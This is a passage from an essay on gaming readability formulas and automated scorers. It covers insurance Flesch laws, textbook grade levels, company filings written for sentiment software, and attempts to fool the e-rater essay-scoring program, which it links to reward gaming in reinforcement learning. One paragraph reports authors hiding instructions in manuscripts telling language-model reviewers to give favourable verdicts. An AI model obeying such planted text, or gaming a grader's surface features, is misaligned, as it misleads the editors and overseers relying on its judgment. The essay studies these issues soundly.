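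The other approach drew on research into how people process language. The Charrows removed distracting phrases, brought the main ideas forward, and kept passive and embedded constructions only where the context supported them. In the original instruction on contributory negligence, "an essential factor" was that the negligence "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury". In the revision, a negligent plaintiff "actually helped cause his own injury". Both full sentences have 17 words and about 32 syllables, so both score at grade 13.3 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. Such revisions significantly improved people's ability to recall and paraphrase the instructions, although the scores hardly changed.

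Later work on jury instructions supports the same conclusion. In *Tackling Legalese* (2014), people heard six instructions and answered true-or-false questions about them. They did significantly worse on instructions that contained passive verbs or took information for granted. A second experiment found that plain-English versions without these features improved comprehension. The Flesch formulas measure neither feature, although removing them could indirectly change a text's score.

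A revision can help readers while making the score worse. Anderson and Davison cite Beck, McKeown and colleagues (1984), who revised two stories from school readers for third-graders. They clarified what pronouns referred to, explained unfamiliar concepts and spelled out how the events were connected. Skilled and less skilled readers alike recalled the central parts of the stories better, although the revised versions scored a full grade higher on a standard formula. An editor working to a grade limit would have had to reject these changes or offset them.

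Britton and Gülgöz (1991) took a similar approach with adults in *Using Kintsch's Computational Model to Improve Instructional Text*. They used a theory of reading to find places in a history text where readers had to infer the link between one statement and the next, and then added those links. People recalled the revised text better than the original. The edit to the sentence about bark did the opposite, creating a gap for the reader to fill.

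But spelling out every link between ideas can hold back readers who know more about the subject. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) gave school students science texts that varied in cohesion, or how explicitly they connected their ideas. Students who knew little about the subject benefited from the more cohesive versions. Those who knew more did better with the least cohesive version on tasks that required deeper understanding, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

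Some of the better evidence for lowering scores comes from magazines. DuBay's survey describes a 1947 experiment by Donald Murphy, the editor of a farming magazine, who printed easier and harder versions of the same article in different copies of one issue. When an article on nylon went from ninth-grade to sixth-grade level, readership rose by more than 40 percent. This is a real benefit, because people learn nothing from an article they give up on, and a comprehension test given to a hall full of recruits would miss it. However, Murphy measured whether people read the article, not whether they understood it. The rewriting may also have made the article livelier or better organised, and any of these changes could have attracted readers.

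Duffy and U'Ren offer a general explanation for successes like this. Conscientious writers use simple words and sentences, but they also organise their material well and provide examples and transitions. When such a writer revises a leaflet, its score and its readers' understanding may both improve, even if the simpler words and sentences contribute little to that understanding.

Even a sensible reviser can misjudge which words are simple. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019) describes the revision of an apartment lease for tenants with low incomes and weak reading skills. The revisers changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money", which has three fewer syllables, more common words and a better score on every formula. Most of their changes worked well with tenants, but this one did not. The article notes that adults who read at a child's level still know many words a child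 would not, and "security deposit" is probably one of them for anyone who has rented a home.

### A few writers and one round of changes

These experiments tested only a few revisions, written by a few people. Duffy and U'Ren applied one set of rules to eight passages, and Green and Olsen used two stories. A different editor might have done better or worse with the same material, so the results cannot establish that lowering a score never helps. Duffy and U'Ren expected simplification to work on extremely difficult texts, where readers don't know much of the vocabulary and have to do more than look something up.

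The evidence that revising texts to fit readability formulas does harm is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help. The evidence of harm comes mainly from some of the jury instructions and the linguists' analyses of adapted texts. Giles found that technical communicators had objected to the formulas for decades without running their own readability experiments.

The writers in these studies were also under little pressure to raise their scores. They usually revised a text once, following rules set in advance, and nobody paid them for higher scores. A writer who checks the score after every change and keeps only the changes that improve it might discover edits that the researchers never thought to test.

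### Klare's distinction between predicting and producing

Klare replied to the critics in 1981 by repeating an earlier distinction. He defended using a formula to predict how difficult a text will be, but not to produce clear writing. As Duffy and U'Ren explain his position, a score can still help writers as long as they do not write to the formula. They should look for familiar, concrete words and direct sentences, which will usually be shorter anyway. Writing to the formula differs largely in attitude, because the writer looks for any short word instead of a good one.

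This answers part of the criticism. Klare agreed with the critics that writers should not edit for the score, so he would not have defended the split sentence about bark. The correlations across the Navy passages support his claim that formulas can predict difficulty.

Klare's positive advice is harder to defend, because Duffy and U'Ren's Navy revisions followed guidelines for readable writing rather than the formula. They also tested the revisions under the conditions in which Klare had said simplification should work. The readers were poorly motivated and unfamiliar with the topics, and in the second experiment they were short of time. The revisers had changed both words and sentences substantially. For the weakest readers in the second experiment, the passages went from about three grades above their reading level to about two grades below it. Klare could best reply that the revisers applied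 the guidelines too rigidly, and the army's "look-out" gives him some support.

The advice is also difficult to follow when a score is compulsory. A writer who must bring a draft from grade 11 down to grade 8 can add examples, improve the layout or reorganise the argument, but these changes will have little effect on the score. To reach grade 8, the writer has to change the words and sentences.

A readability formula can mislead even someone who uses it only to predict difficulty, as Klare recommends, if a text was rewritten to improve its score. An official using the Navy formula to choose between an original passage and its fully simplified version would find them six grades apart, although recruits understood them about equally well. Comparing two simplified passages would have been safer, since both had gone through the same revision and the formula still ranked the simplified passages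 fairly well by difficulty.

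## How writers responded when a score decided the outcome: field records

A score could decide whether a state bought a publisher's schoolbook or allowed an insurer to sell a policy, so publishers and insurers had a lot at stake, unlike the writers in the rewriting experiments. More recently, listed companies have had to consider that investors use software to score the wording of company reports.

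Writers can change a text to meet a required score without gaming the metric. An insurer might reach the score by cutting obsolete clauses and putting the rest into familiar words, which is presumably what legislators wanted. It might also game the rule by turning commas into semicolons, if the rule counts a semicolon as the end of a sentence. Both methods could earn the same score, so to tell honest compliance from gaming, a researcher needs the successive drafts, an account from the people who made the changes, or a test of readers. Most field records contain only a rule and some finished texts.

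Field records are also weak evidence about cause. Duffy and U'Ren chose which Navy passages to simplify and kept everything else the same. In the field, a legislature may pass a readability law while consumers are complaining and insurers are already rewriting their forms, so a difference between older and newer policies could have several causes.

### Schoolbooks sold by reading level

Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) described the American schoolbook market in *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*. Many educators believed that pupils could understand only books written at their own grade level. Textbook committees asked for specific reading levels, and some states would not consider a series without them. A publisher whose science book scored two grades too high could therefore lose the sale.

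A publisher had some room to improve a book's reported level without editing a word. The level was typically an average over a few sampled passages, and buyers usually received no information about the sampling. Armbruster and colleagues scored four random passages from a fifth-grade social studies book on the Fry graph, a chart based on sentence length and syllables. The passages came out at grades 4, 7, 8 and 11. The four average 7.5, but the two easiest average 5.5 and the two hardest 9.5. The level also depended on the formula. A single passage from a sixth-grade science book scored 3.1 on one formula, 4 on another, 4.2 on a third and 7 on the Fry graph.

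The other option was to edit the text, which word processors had made easier. Armbruster and colleagues imagine the author of a biology textbook whose draft chapter scores too high. When she simplifies the vocabulary, she gets "A cell is made of living stuff", which would embarrass a respectable biologist. When she shortens the sentences, her explanation of why the pores in a leaf close at night becomes: "Photosynthesis becomes slower. The carbon dioxide in the air spaces builds up." This doesn't explain why slower photosynthesis should lead to more carbon dioxide. For her own satisfaction, she then writes a better version that restores "because" and "consequently" and adds that the plant goes on producing carbon dioxide in the dark, but she has to throw it away.

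The full choppy paragraph scores at about grade 5.5 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, and the better one scores at about grade 8. They have almost the same number of syllables per word, so nearly all the difference comes from sentence length, which averages 6.2 words in the choppy paragraph and 12.6 in the better one. A committee with a sixth-grade limit would accept the choppy paragraph, even though it leaves out the explanation.

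The author and both paragraphs are invented, however, so they show what the purchasing rule rewarded, not what any publisher did. Real adaptations, such as the split sentence about bark and the two picture books that Green and Olsen tested, show that publishers did shorten sentences and remove connecting words. Their motive is less certain, because an editor who believed that short sentences help children would have made many of the same cuts as one who cared only about the sale.

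Armbruster and colleagues wanted committees to stop demanding particular readability levels and publishers to stop writing to the formula. They thought the problem of matching books to pupils was "vastly overrated", because children can read texts across a wide range of difficulty and probably benefit from doing so. Where a match was needed, they trusted teachers and librarians who had seen many children with many books.

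### Minimum Flesch scores for insurance policies

American states began to set readability requirements for insurance in the mid to late 1970s. According to Cogan's *Readability, Contracts of Recurring Use* (2010), governments were then promoting "plain language" standards that depended on an official's judgment, and insurers worried that different states would judge the same wording differently. In 1977 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, set up a task force to write uniform standards for life insurance. The task force adopted Flesch Reading Ease, which three states were already using.

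An insurer can compute a policy's Flesch score before filing it and know that every regulator will get the same result. That predictability addressed the industry's worry, but it also lets a drafter test each change against the rule.

Florida Statutes' *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023) sets out a typical rule, in force for forms filed since October 1983. A policy must score at least 45 on the Flesch reading ease test. A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 46.1, just enough to pass. A company officer certifies the score, and the regulator may accept a lower one, for example where the law dictates the wording. The rule also requires spaced paragraphs, prominent section titles, a table of contents or index in longer policies, and no "unnecessarily long, complicated, or obscure" words or sentences.

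The score depends heavily on the counting rules, which treat any unit of words ending in a full stop, semicolon or colon as a sentence. A 60-word exclusion clause with 1.6 syllables per word would score 10.6 as a single sentence, but 51.2 if the drafter divided it into three equal parts by changing two commas to semicolons. Flesch's theory that readers sum up the meaning at each break gives the rule some support, but probably not enough to justify a 40-point increase.

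The count also leaves out medical terms, words that the policy defines, and language that the law requires, if the insurer identifies and certifies it. A 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 170 syllables scores 42.7 and fails. If it uses the word "deductible" five times and the policy defines that word somewhere, those five words and their 20 syllables drop out, and the score rises to 54.0. The definition may well help a reader, so adding it could be compliance, gaming or both.

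In Florida, insurers may also score a policy of more than 10,000 words from two 200-word samples per page, and the statute does not require them to pick the samples at random. A policy in another language passes automatically if the insurer certifies that it is a translation of an English one that passed. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Flesch scale analysis readability score, procedures*, when a dictionary gives a word more than one pronunciation, the insurer may count the one with fewer syllables.

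The thresholds are modest. NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a chart kept by the commissioners' association, gives a minimum Flesch score of 40 for homeowners' policies in Arizona, 45 for policies in Connecticut, and 50 or a tenth-grade level for car insurance in Colorado. All three scores are below the 60 that Flesch set for plain English. Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no readability provision.

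These statutes show what an insurer may do, but they don't establish that any insurer added semicolons or definitions to improve a policy's score. Insurers did have a fairly clear motive to edit as little as possible. Cogan, who worked for Rhode Island's health insurance regulator, reports that insurers and their lawyers defended difficult wording by saying that courts had already interpreted it. A company that values a clause for that reason would rather change the punctuation than the wording.

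Texas requires consumer banking contracts to meet Flesch-Kincaid scores as Microsoft Word calculates them, according to The Conversation's *If small print terms and conditions require a PhD to read*. Karen Schriver, a document design specialist quoted by Giles, thinks Word's readability display taught many people to believe that running a formula would tell them whether a document was understandable.

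### Whether insurance policies became clearer

The laws have probably raised scores. Cogan's office scored 55 health insurance documents that insurers filed in Rhode Island in 2007, before the state had a limit, and that the state approved for use. Their average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 15.45, about the level of a third-year university student, and they ranged from 9.4 to 30.4. The average adult in the state read at eighth-grade level, and eighth grade became the limit in August 2010. British policies in the sample that The Conversation describes also fell short of the American thresholds. Both findings suggest that insurers without a limit write text that is harder to read than the laws allow, but neither shows what they wrote once a limit applied.

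In Insurance Journal (2018), a trade writer scored a passage from an 1860 fire insurance policy at 28.8 and one from a modern HO-3, the standard American homeowners' policy, at 55.1. One passage from each period is very thin evidence, and English prose changed a good deal in those years independently of insurance regulation. The writer also scored a nineteenth-century-style biography of Patrick Henry at 46.3 and a recent book at 77.6, a similar gap between two books that no readability law covered.

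A score of 55.1 would meet the requirements in Florida, Connecticut and Arizona. In *Read But Not Understood*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand this kind of policy. They gave about 2,500 American homeowners descriptions of possible losses and asked how likely a typical policy was to cover each one. Some participants also saw the relevant excerpts from the 2010 version of the HO-3, the most common template in the country. The researchers analyzed seven scenarios in which the answer was clear from the policy.

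Reading the policy excerpts made people less accurate in three of the seven scenarios, by about 18 to 33 percentage points, although the researchers had expected it to help in all of them. It made no significant difference in a fourth scenario and improved accuracy in the other three by about 13 to 34 points. Among those who read the excerpts, roughly 20 to 72 percent answered correctly, depending on the scenario. Reading them also made people more confident, including in their wrong answers, as co-author Kyle Logue points out in University of Michigan Law School's *Logue on New Research Suggesting Many Homeowners Don't Understand Their Insurance Policy* (2026).

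Schwarcz and colleagues blame the policy's structure, although they call this conclusion speculative. The misleading excerpts opened with a broad promise of coverage and limited it in a later exclusion. Someone who stopped reading after the promise, or stopped reading carefully, would come away with the wrong answer. A Flesch score does not measure the order of sentences, so moving the exclusion to the top of the section would not change it.

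The experiment compares people who read a policy with people who did not, so it can't show whether readability laws improved policies or made them worse. Without those laws, the HO-3 might have been even more confusing. To find out, a researcher would need to test readers on the same insurers' forms from before and after a law, and on forms from states without one. Michael Blasie counted 778 plain-language laws across the United States, and the abstract in Public Citizen's *Blasie on Plain Language Laws* describes all but a handful as untracked and unstudied.

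Insurance Journal's *I'm not convinced the readability laws work* (2019) complains that Florida's law ignores vocabulary and doesn't address what policies contain. The complaint about vocabulary is not quite right, since the statute forbids needlessly obscure words. However, the ban on obscure words leaves room for argument, while the Flesch minimum is a number that an officer can certify. It would be natural for insurers to put most of their effort into the number. (The same article scores the Florida section itself at 50, so it would pass its own test.)

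Arbel (2024) takes a more favourable view of consumer contracts. *The Readability of Contracts* analysed 2 million contracts from several decades and found little support for the claim that most adults cannot read them. David Hoffman, a law professor, summarises the results in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*. Consumer contracts are long, but on a composite of existing readability measures they are on average about as readable as magazine articles and online news. Over time, consumer contracts and privacy policies have become more readable and concise or have held steady.

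This is good evidence against a general crisis in the scores. It is weaker evidence about whether readers understand the contracts, particularly those legally required to reach a certain score, because their drafters may have written them to satisfy the formula.

### The Fog index and company reports

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Researchers in accounting and finance have often measured how readable these reports are with the Fog index, which Robert Gunning published in 1952. It estimates the years of schooling that a reader needs:

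Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word has more than two syllables. A text with 20 words per sentence and 15 percent complex words scores 0.4 × (20 + 15), or 14. The SEC has considered using the index to help identify badly written filings, according to Loughran and McDonald, finance professors at the University of Notre Dame.

*Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) argues that neither half of the formula suits financial documents. Counting complex words is misleading because business writing is full of long words that investors know well. For example, "The company's management expects operating revenue to increase" has eight words, four of them complex. A report written entirely in such sentences would score 23.2, which implies more schooling than a doctorate, although investors would easily understand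 it. Sentence length is hard to measure because 10-Ks contain tables, abbreviations, numbered lists and unusual headings, so a program often cannot tell where a sentence ends.

"Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures" proposed defining readability as "the effective communication of valuation-relevant information", meaning whatever helps an investor judge what a company is worth. It recommended the size of the 10-K's computer file as a simple proxy, having found that this worked better than the Fog index. File size is a cruder surface feature than those in the Fog index, but it may describe existing reports well because companies with complicated affairs tend to file long ones. It would probably work badly as a limit that companies had to meet, since deleting useful detail would shrink a file as effectively as deleting padding.

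Their criticism affects how to read long-term trends. *Lost in the fog* applied the index to management's discussion of results in nearly 200,000 10-Ks over 26 years and found that the schooling needed to understand the text rose by almost a month each year, or about two years in all. Reports may well have become harder to follow, but the index cannot distinguish that from an increase in long but familiar business terms or in lists that a program mistakes for long sentences.

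Nobody required a particular Fog score during this time, so the trend doesn't show gaming. If anything, a company with bad results has a reason to write obscurely, which would worsen its score. Companies had a clearer reason to manage the other scores that investors' software computed from their filings.

### Companies that write for investors' software

Investment firms use programs to download filings and measure their tone. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published an early and influential tool for this, a list of words that are negative in a financial context. A program divides the number of listed words in a filing by the filing's length. A 10,000-word report with 200 listed words has a negative share of 2 percent. If the company replaces 40 of them with milder phrases that are not on the list, the share falls to about 1.6 percent, even though the business has not changed.

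Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, investigated whether companies respond to having their filings read by software. They estimated how much software read each company's filings from the number of automated downloads and, separately, from the share of the company held by investors equipped with AI. They then compared these estimates with how easily a program could process the filings and how negative software rated their wording.

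Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for machines to process and toned down language that algorithms treat as unfavourable. Cao and colleagues used the publication of the 2011 list to test whether machine readership explained the fall in measured negativity, since companies could not have avoided the list's words before it was published. They also used the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that takes account of a word's context. Both tests supported their explanation.

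The pattern also fits a deliberate response. It was stronger among companies with more to gain from a favourable reading, such as those needing outside finance, and where playing down bad news was less risky because investors were less likely to sue.

This is the strongest causal evidence in these field records, although machine readers were not randomly distributed among companies. The companies that software reads heavily may be larger, better advised or quicker to follow financial research. Better news would also reduce the number of negative words, but it is hard to see why news would improve when a word list was published, and mainly at those companies.

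Preparing a table that software can extract without errors is honest compliance, because it helps the investors who use the software and probably harms no one else. Replacing a listed word with a euphemism is gaming if the facts are the same, because the company looks healthier to the software without being healthier. But some replacements may have been more accurate than the original wording. A lower count of negative words doesn't show which kind of replacement a company made, or whether any investor was misled.

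A company whose tone affects its share price is closer to the situation in reinforcement learning than an insurer subject to readability laws. The insurer gains nothing from a score of 60 when the minimum is 45, so it has no reason to keep editing for the score once its insurance policy passes. The company can gain from every further improvement, and so can a model in training, as long as its reward can still rise.

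### Writing for language models

By 2026, advisers were telling companies how to draft filings for chatbots. Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026), an article from a public relations trade site, recommends attaching numbers to specific claims, using the same name for a business throughout, and describing risks specifically. Its stated aim is to stop ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity from distorting a company's position when an analyst asks for a summary. Articles like this promote a service, and this one is evidence that the advice is available but not that companies have followed it.

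Most of the advice would also help a human reader, and it concerns models that summarise documents rather than grade them. But when an LLM judge helps decide whether a journal accepts a paper, an employer interviews an applicant or a student passes a course, the writer has a reason to learn what the judge rates highly, much as a publisher had to learn a state's formula.

In 2025, some researchers were found to have hidden instructions in their manuscripts telling any language model used as a reviewer to give a favourable verdict. The trick relies on the model following text it should only be assessing, which makes it different from gaming surface features. It wouldn't work on a readability formula, which would count the words of the instruction like any others. It also leaves evidence of intent, because an author has no honest reason to address a reviewer in white text on a white page.

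Surface features in a finished text don't prove that its writer was gaming a score. A CV may contain headings, bullet points and confident phrases because the applicant thinks screening software rewards them, because a careers adviser recommended them, or because a chatbot wrote the draft and uses them by default. The CV could be identical in all three cases, and each feature might also help a busy human reader. Student essays present the same difficulty.

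Counts of such features in CVs, manuscripts or essays from 2025 and 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about gaming, because people began writing with language models in the same years that institutions began grading with them. A journal or university could get better evidence by announcing on a fixed date that an LLM judge would grade only some submissions, then comparing how the two groups changed. If it published the rubric later, it could also check whether writers adapted to the criteria, as companies did when they used fewer of the words on the 2011 list.

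## Deliberate attempts to fool essay-scoring software

Field records rarely show why a writer changed a text. In tests of essay-scoring software, the motive is known, because the people who wrote or altered the essays were openly trying to earn undeserved marks. The software is also harder to fool than a readability formula, because it usually combines many features instead of two and its developers fit it to the marks that trained graders gave to real essays.

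### Page's trins and proxes

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities a teacher looks for from the features a computer can count. In a 1966 article, Page called such a quality (the construct) a "trin", from "intrinsic", and the countable feature that stands in for it (the proxy) a "prox", from "approximation". One of Page's examples, quoted in Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), is diction. A computer could not tell whether a student had chosen apt words, but it could find the proportion of words that were missing from a list of common ones. Students with better diction would probably use more of these less common words.

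Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, opposes the use of essay-scoring software in important exams. He compares a prox to a home library. Full shelves suggest that the owner is well read, but an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

### How e-rater computed a score

Educational Testing Service (ETS) is the American organisation behind the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, and the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. It has used a scoring program called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006) describe the second version in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*. It computed ten features:

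- Four rates of error, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style.
- Organisation, which depends on the number of discourse units, such as a thesis, a main point or a conclusion. The program compares the units it finds with those of a five-paragraph essay, and gives no credit for main points beyond the third.
- Development, which is the average length of those units.
- Two measures of vocabulary, one for how rare the words are and one for how many letters they have.
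- Two comparisons between the essay's words and those in sample essays on the same topic that human graders had already marked.

The program puts the features on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely essays vary on that feature. It then takes a weighted average and converts it to the marking range, usually 1 to 6. ETS could find the weights by regression on human grades, as the Navy had done with sailors' test results, or ask experts to set them. In the regressions, organisation and development generally received the largest weights. The two comparisons with sample essays, which come closest to checking content, together received an average of 15 percent of the weight.

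With a weighted average, strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another. If, hypothetically, development had a weight of 20 percent and grammar 5 percent, discourse units one standard deviation longer than average would offset grammar four standard deviations worse than average. Long, rare words worsen a text's score on a readability formula but improve an essay's score on e-rater.

Attali and Burstein tried to make the features independent of essay length, but length still affected them. The program adds 1 to each error count before dividing by the number of words, so an essay with no grammatical errors has an error rate of 0.004 if it has 250 words and 0.002 if it has 500, and the longer essay counts as more accurate. Perelman reports in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that two ETS researchers later found organisation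 and development so closely related to the number of words that they could replace both with the word count.

Length is a reasonable proxy for writing ability in a short test, because good writers can usually write more in the time. Human graders tend to give longer essays higher marks, and a program fitted to those marks learns to do the same. Perelman estimates that length accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in marks when students have 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they have an hour, and 10 percent or less when they have three days. Attali and Burstein acknowledged that a program that measured only length could agree with a human grader almost as well as a second human grader does. They wrote, "Clearly, such a system is not valid," and argued that agreement with human marks was not enough to validate a scoring program.

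E-rater did fairly well on essays by people who weren't trying to fool it. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises a study in which about 1,700 prospective graduate students each wrote two essays. An early version of e-rater came within one point of a human grader 93 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for two human graders. Its marks correlated with the quality of the students' coursework at 0.24, compared with 0.31 for one human grader's marks. The next step was to test e-rater on essays by writers who knew what it measured.

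### Experts, synonyms and repeated answers

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked experts in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that e-rater would mark too high or too low. Human graders marked the same essays for comparison. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that the experts found it easier to get a mark that was too high than too low. Repeating the same paragraphs many times worked, as did using varied sentence structures, sophisticated vocabulary and phrases that signal the structure of an argument.

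Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater could fail if it were the only grader in an important exam. A follow-up chapter by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) in *Stumping e-rater* reports that ETS changed later versions to flag repetition and send those essays to human graders. This fixed the crudest tactic but did nothing about sophisticated vocabulary or signal phrases, which are harder to ban because good writers use them too.

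Exam candidates don't have an expert's time to experiment, but they could memorise their own lists of impressive synonyms. Bejar, Flor and colleagues simulated this in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (2014), using a program to replace up to 5 percent of the words in real GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 percent of the essays kept the same e-rater score, and only a fraction of scores went up.

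The result is reassuring about small numbers of substitutions. Replacing one word in twenty with a synonym three letters longer raises the average word length by only 0.15 letters, and word length was one feature among many. Perelman objects that 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only ten words. A well-drilled candidate could probably replace more than that, and could also lengthen the essay.

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general way to measure how easily a scoring program can be fooled. A researcher takes a set of real answers, alters them all in the same way and scores them again. The average change is the score lift:

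Score lift = average score of the altered answers − average score of the original answers

The researchers tested three open-source programs that had done best in a competition for scoring short answers. An ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), appears to describe the same experiment in detail. The researchers added up to two extra copies of each answer, up to 30 words from the question, and up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. They tried these changes separately and in combination on ten questions, then recorded which combination raised scores most.

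The three programs differed considerably in how easily they were fooled. One program's scores rose by more than a full point on four of the ten questions when the most effective combination of tricks was used for each question. Repeating an answer twice raised that program's scores by 0.18 points on average and affected the others less. All three gave some credit for random words copied from the question. Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could judge a program's susceptibility from its design alone, so developers would have to test it.

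Higgins and Heilman's search for the best combination of tactics is closer to reinforcement learning than anything the earlier experts or editors did. Bejar and colleagues chose one alteration and measured its effect, whereas Higgins and Heilman used the program's scores to choose among dozens. A tactic that looks weak on its own may do more damage in such a search.

### Nonsense from the BABEL generator

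Defenders of automated scoring often said that expert writers could fool the software but students could not. Perelman tested this claim with a program that did not understand what it wrote. He and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL) in 2014, meeting weekly for four weeks. Given one to three keywords, it produces an essay of long, rare words in roughly grammatical sentences. One essay that received the top mark includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

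BABEL essays scored well on all four programs that the team could use. These programs may not be representative, since Pearson, another large supplier, had refused to let Perelman test its program in 2012. The team got access to e-rater by paying for Score It Now, a practice website for the GRE. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the scores of 38 essays on a scale of 1 to 6. Sixteen received a 6, 18 received a 5 and four received a 4. The website's comments on such essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

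Longer essays generally scored much higher. BABEL normally writes about 500 words, so Perelman made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random, which is very unlikely to have made the writing clearer. Of the essays with 950 to 999 words, 14 received the top score of 6 and seven received a 5. Of the 17 shorter essays, only two received a 6, and the four that received a 4 all had fewer than 540 words. Another essay, of 1,071 words, received a zero and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

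A program that favours length can also give a good short text a low score. Perelman recounts that Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automated scoring, put the Gettysburg Address through several early programs. The 271-word speech received only 2s and 3s.

E-rater alone marked the BABEL essays, but the actual GRE also used human graders. In 2014, Wendler and Bridgeman described e-rater as a check on the human mark, with a second person reading the essay if the two disagreed. According to an ETS web page that Perelman quoted in 2020, the final mark was instead the average of the two scores when they agreed closely, and a second person read the essay when they didn't. A human grader would have given a BABEL essay a very low mark, and under either rule the disagreement with e-rater would have sent it to a second person. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that e-rater's score did not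 depend on meaning, but not that a candidate could have passed the exam by writing nonsense.

### ETS's detector and Perelman's answer

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 topics, covering five writing tasks from three exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, gave many more 3s on three of the tasks but made little or no difference on the other two.

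They also investigated why the nonsense scored so well. On e-rater's measure of rare vocabulary, the values for the BABEL essays did not overlap with those for real essays. A person might take such extreme values as a sign that something was wrong, but a weighted average simply adds them in. The BABEL essays also scored well because they had few errors that e-rater could detect, and their paragraphs had transition words and varied sentences. The weights came from honestly written essays, in which rare words usually accompanied skill, and the BABEL essays fell far outside that range.

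ETS could use the same extreme values to detect BABEL essays. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish them from real essays using e-rater's features, and it sorted 41,260 essays it had not seen before without error. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from actual exams. The counts for the five tasks add up to 90 flagged essays, or about 1 in 4,800, although the abstract gives the total as 76, which is the count for one task. Human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score.

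Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist". No candidate could run BABEL during an exam, and its purpose was to expose what e-rater measured. A candidate could, however, learn to imitate BABEL by padding the essay and using memorised long, rare words. Perelman thought the detector would almost certainly miss an essay written that way. He also pointed out that the new e-rater still gave high scores to much of the nonsense it flagged, with nearly all 5s on one of the tasks for English learners.

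Cahill and colleagues agreed with Perelman that no student was likely to write like BABEL, and that an essay mixing sense with nonsense would be harder to identify. But they cited the synonym experiment in doubting that a small amount of nonsense would fool e-rater as successfully. Perelman's prediction about trained students was untested. The experiments covered real essays with up to 5 percent of their words replaced and essays that were complete nonsense, but not the kind of essay most relevant to the dispute, such as a coherent one padded to twice its length with a fifth of its words replaced.

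Perelman's stronger criticism is that the detector left the scoring formula unchanged and added an exception for one kind of essay. A more promising idea in the ETS paper was to measure how closely each pair of content words in an essay is related in meaning, then average the results. On a task that asked for an opinion, real essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093, with very little overlap. On a task that asked candidates to summarise and compare two sources, the real essays averaged only 0.103 and overlapped considerably with the BABEL essays. Relatedness is also a prox, and a student could presumably raise it by repeating near-synonyms of the topic.

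### Coached candidates

The best evidence about real candidates comes from comparing e-rater's marks with those of human graders. In 2012, Brent Bridgeman and two ETS colleagues found that the two sets of marks averaged almost the same for most groups who took the GRE. For candidates from mainland China, however, e-rater's marks on the opinion essay averaged more than half a point higher than the human graders' marks. The gap was 0.6 of a standard deviation (d = 0.60), which is usually considered moderate.

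They offered coaching as one explanation. Schools in mainland China often taught candidates to memorise large chunks of text and reproduce them in the exam. Human graders who noticed that the text was somewhat off topic might mark it down, but e-rater would give high scores for the correct grammar and clear structure. Such candidates would have done what Perelman described, but with memorised sentences instead of long words.

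Perelman suggests that e-rater's difficulty with articles may also have contributed to the gap. The classroom version caught only about 40 percent of errors with "a" and "the", which could help Mandarin speakers. But Wendler and Bridgeman report that the large gap did not appear for candidates from other Asian countries, or from Taiwan, where Mandarin is also spoken. The contrast with Taiwan favours coaching over language as the explanation, though it doesn't settle the matter because the researchers did not know which candidates had memorised their essays. A follow-up study summarised in the same volume found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, overvalued long essays and sometimes undervalued content.

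Human and machine marks can differ even when candidates are not trying to fool the software. E-rater marked African American candidates lower than human graders did, and Perelman suggests that it was good at detecting non-standard verb forms. Something other than the quality of their writing affected their scores, a fault that Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

Teachers had noticed coached essays long before e-rater. In 1983, Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which students used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The human readers saw the pattern at once because they read the essays together. A program that scores each essay separately would probably give credit for the three transition words.

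Testing organisations now try to detect memorised answers with software. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) trained a model on answers that annotators had labelled as templated or not. Each answer had only one annotation, so the researchers could not check how much annotators agreed on what counts as a template. That matters because teachers legitimately teach students standard ways to open a paragraph or introduce an example.

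### The same tactics on newer graders

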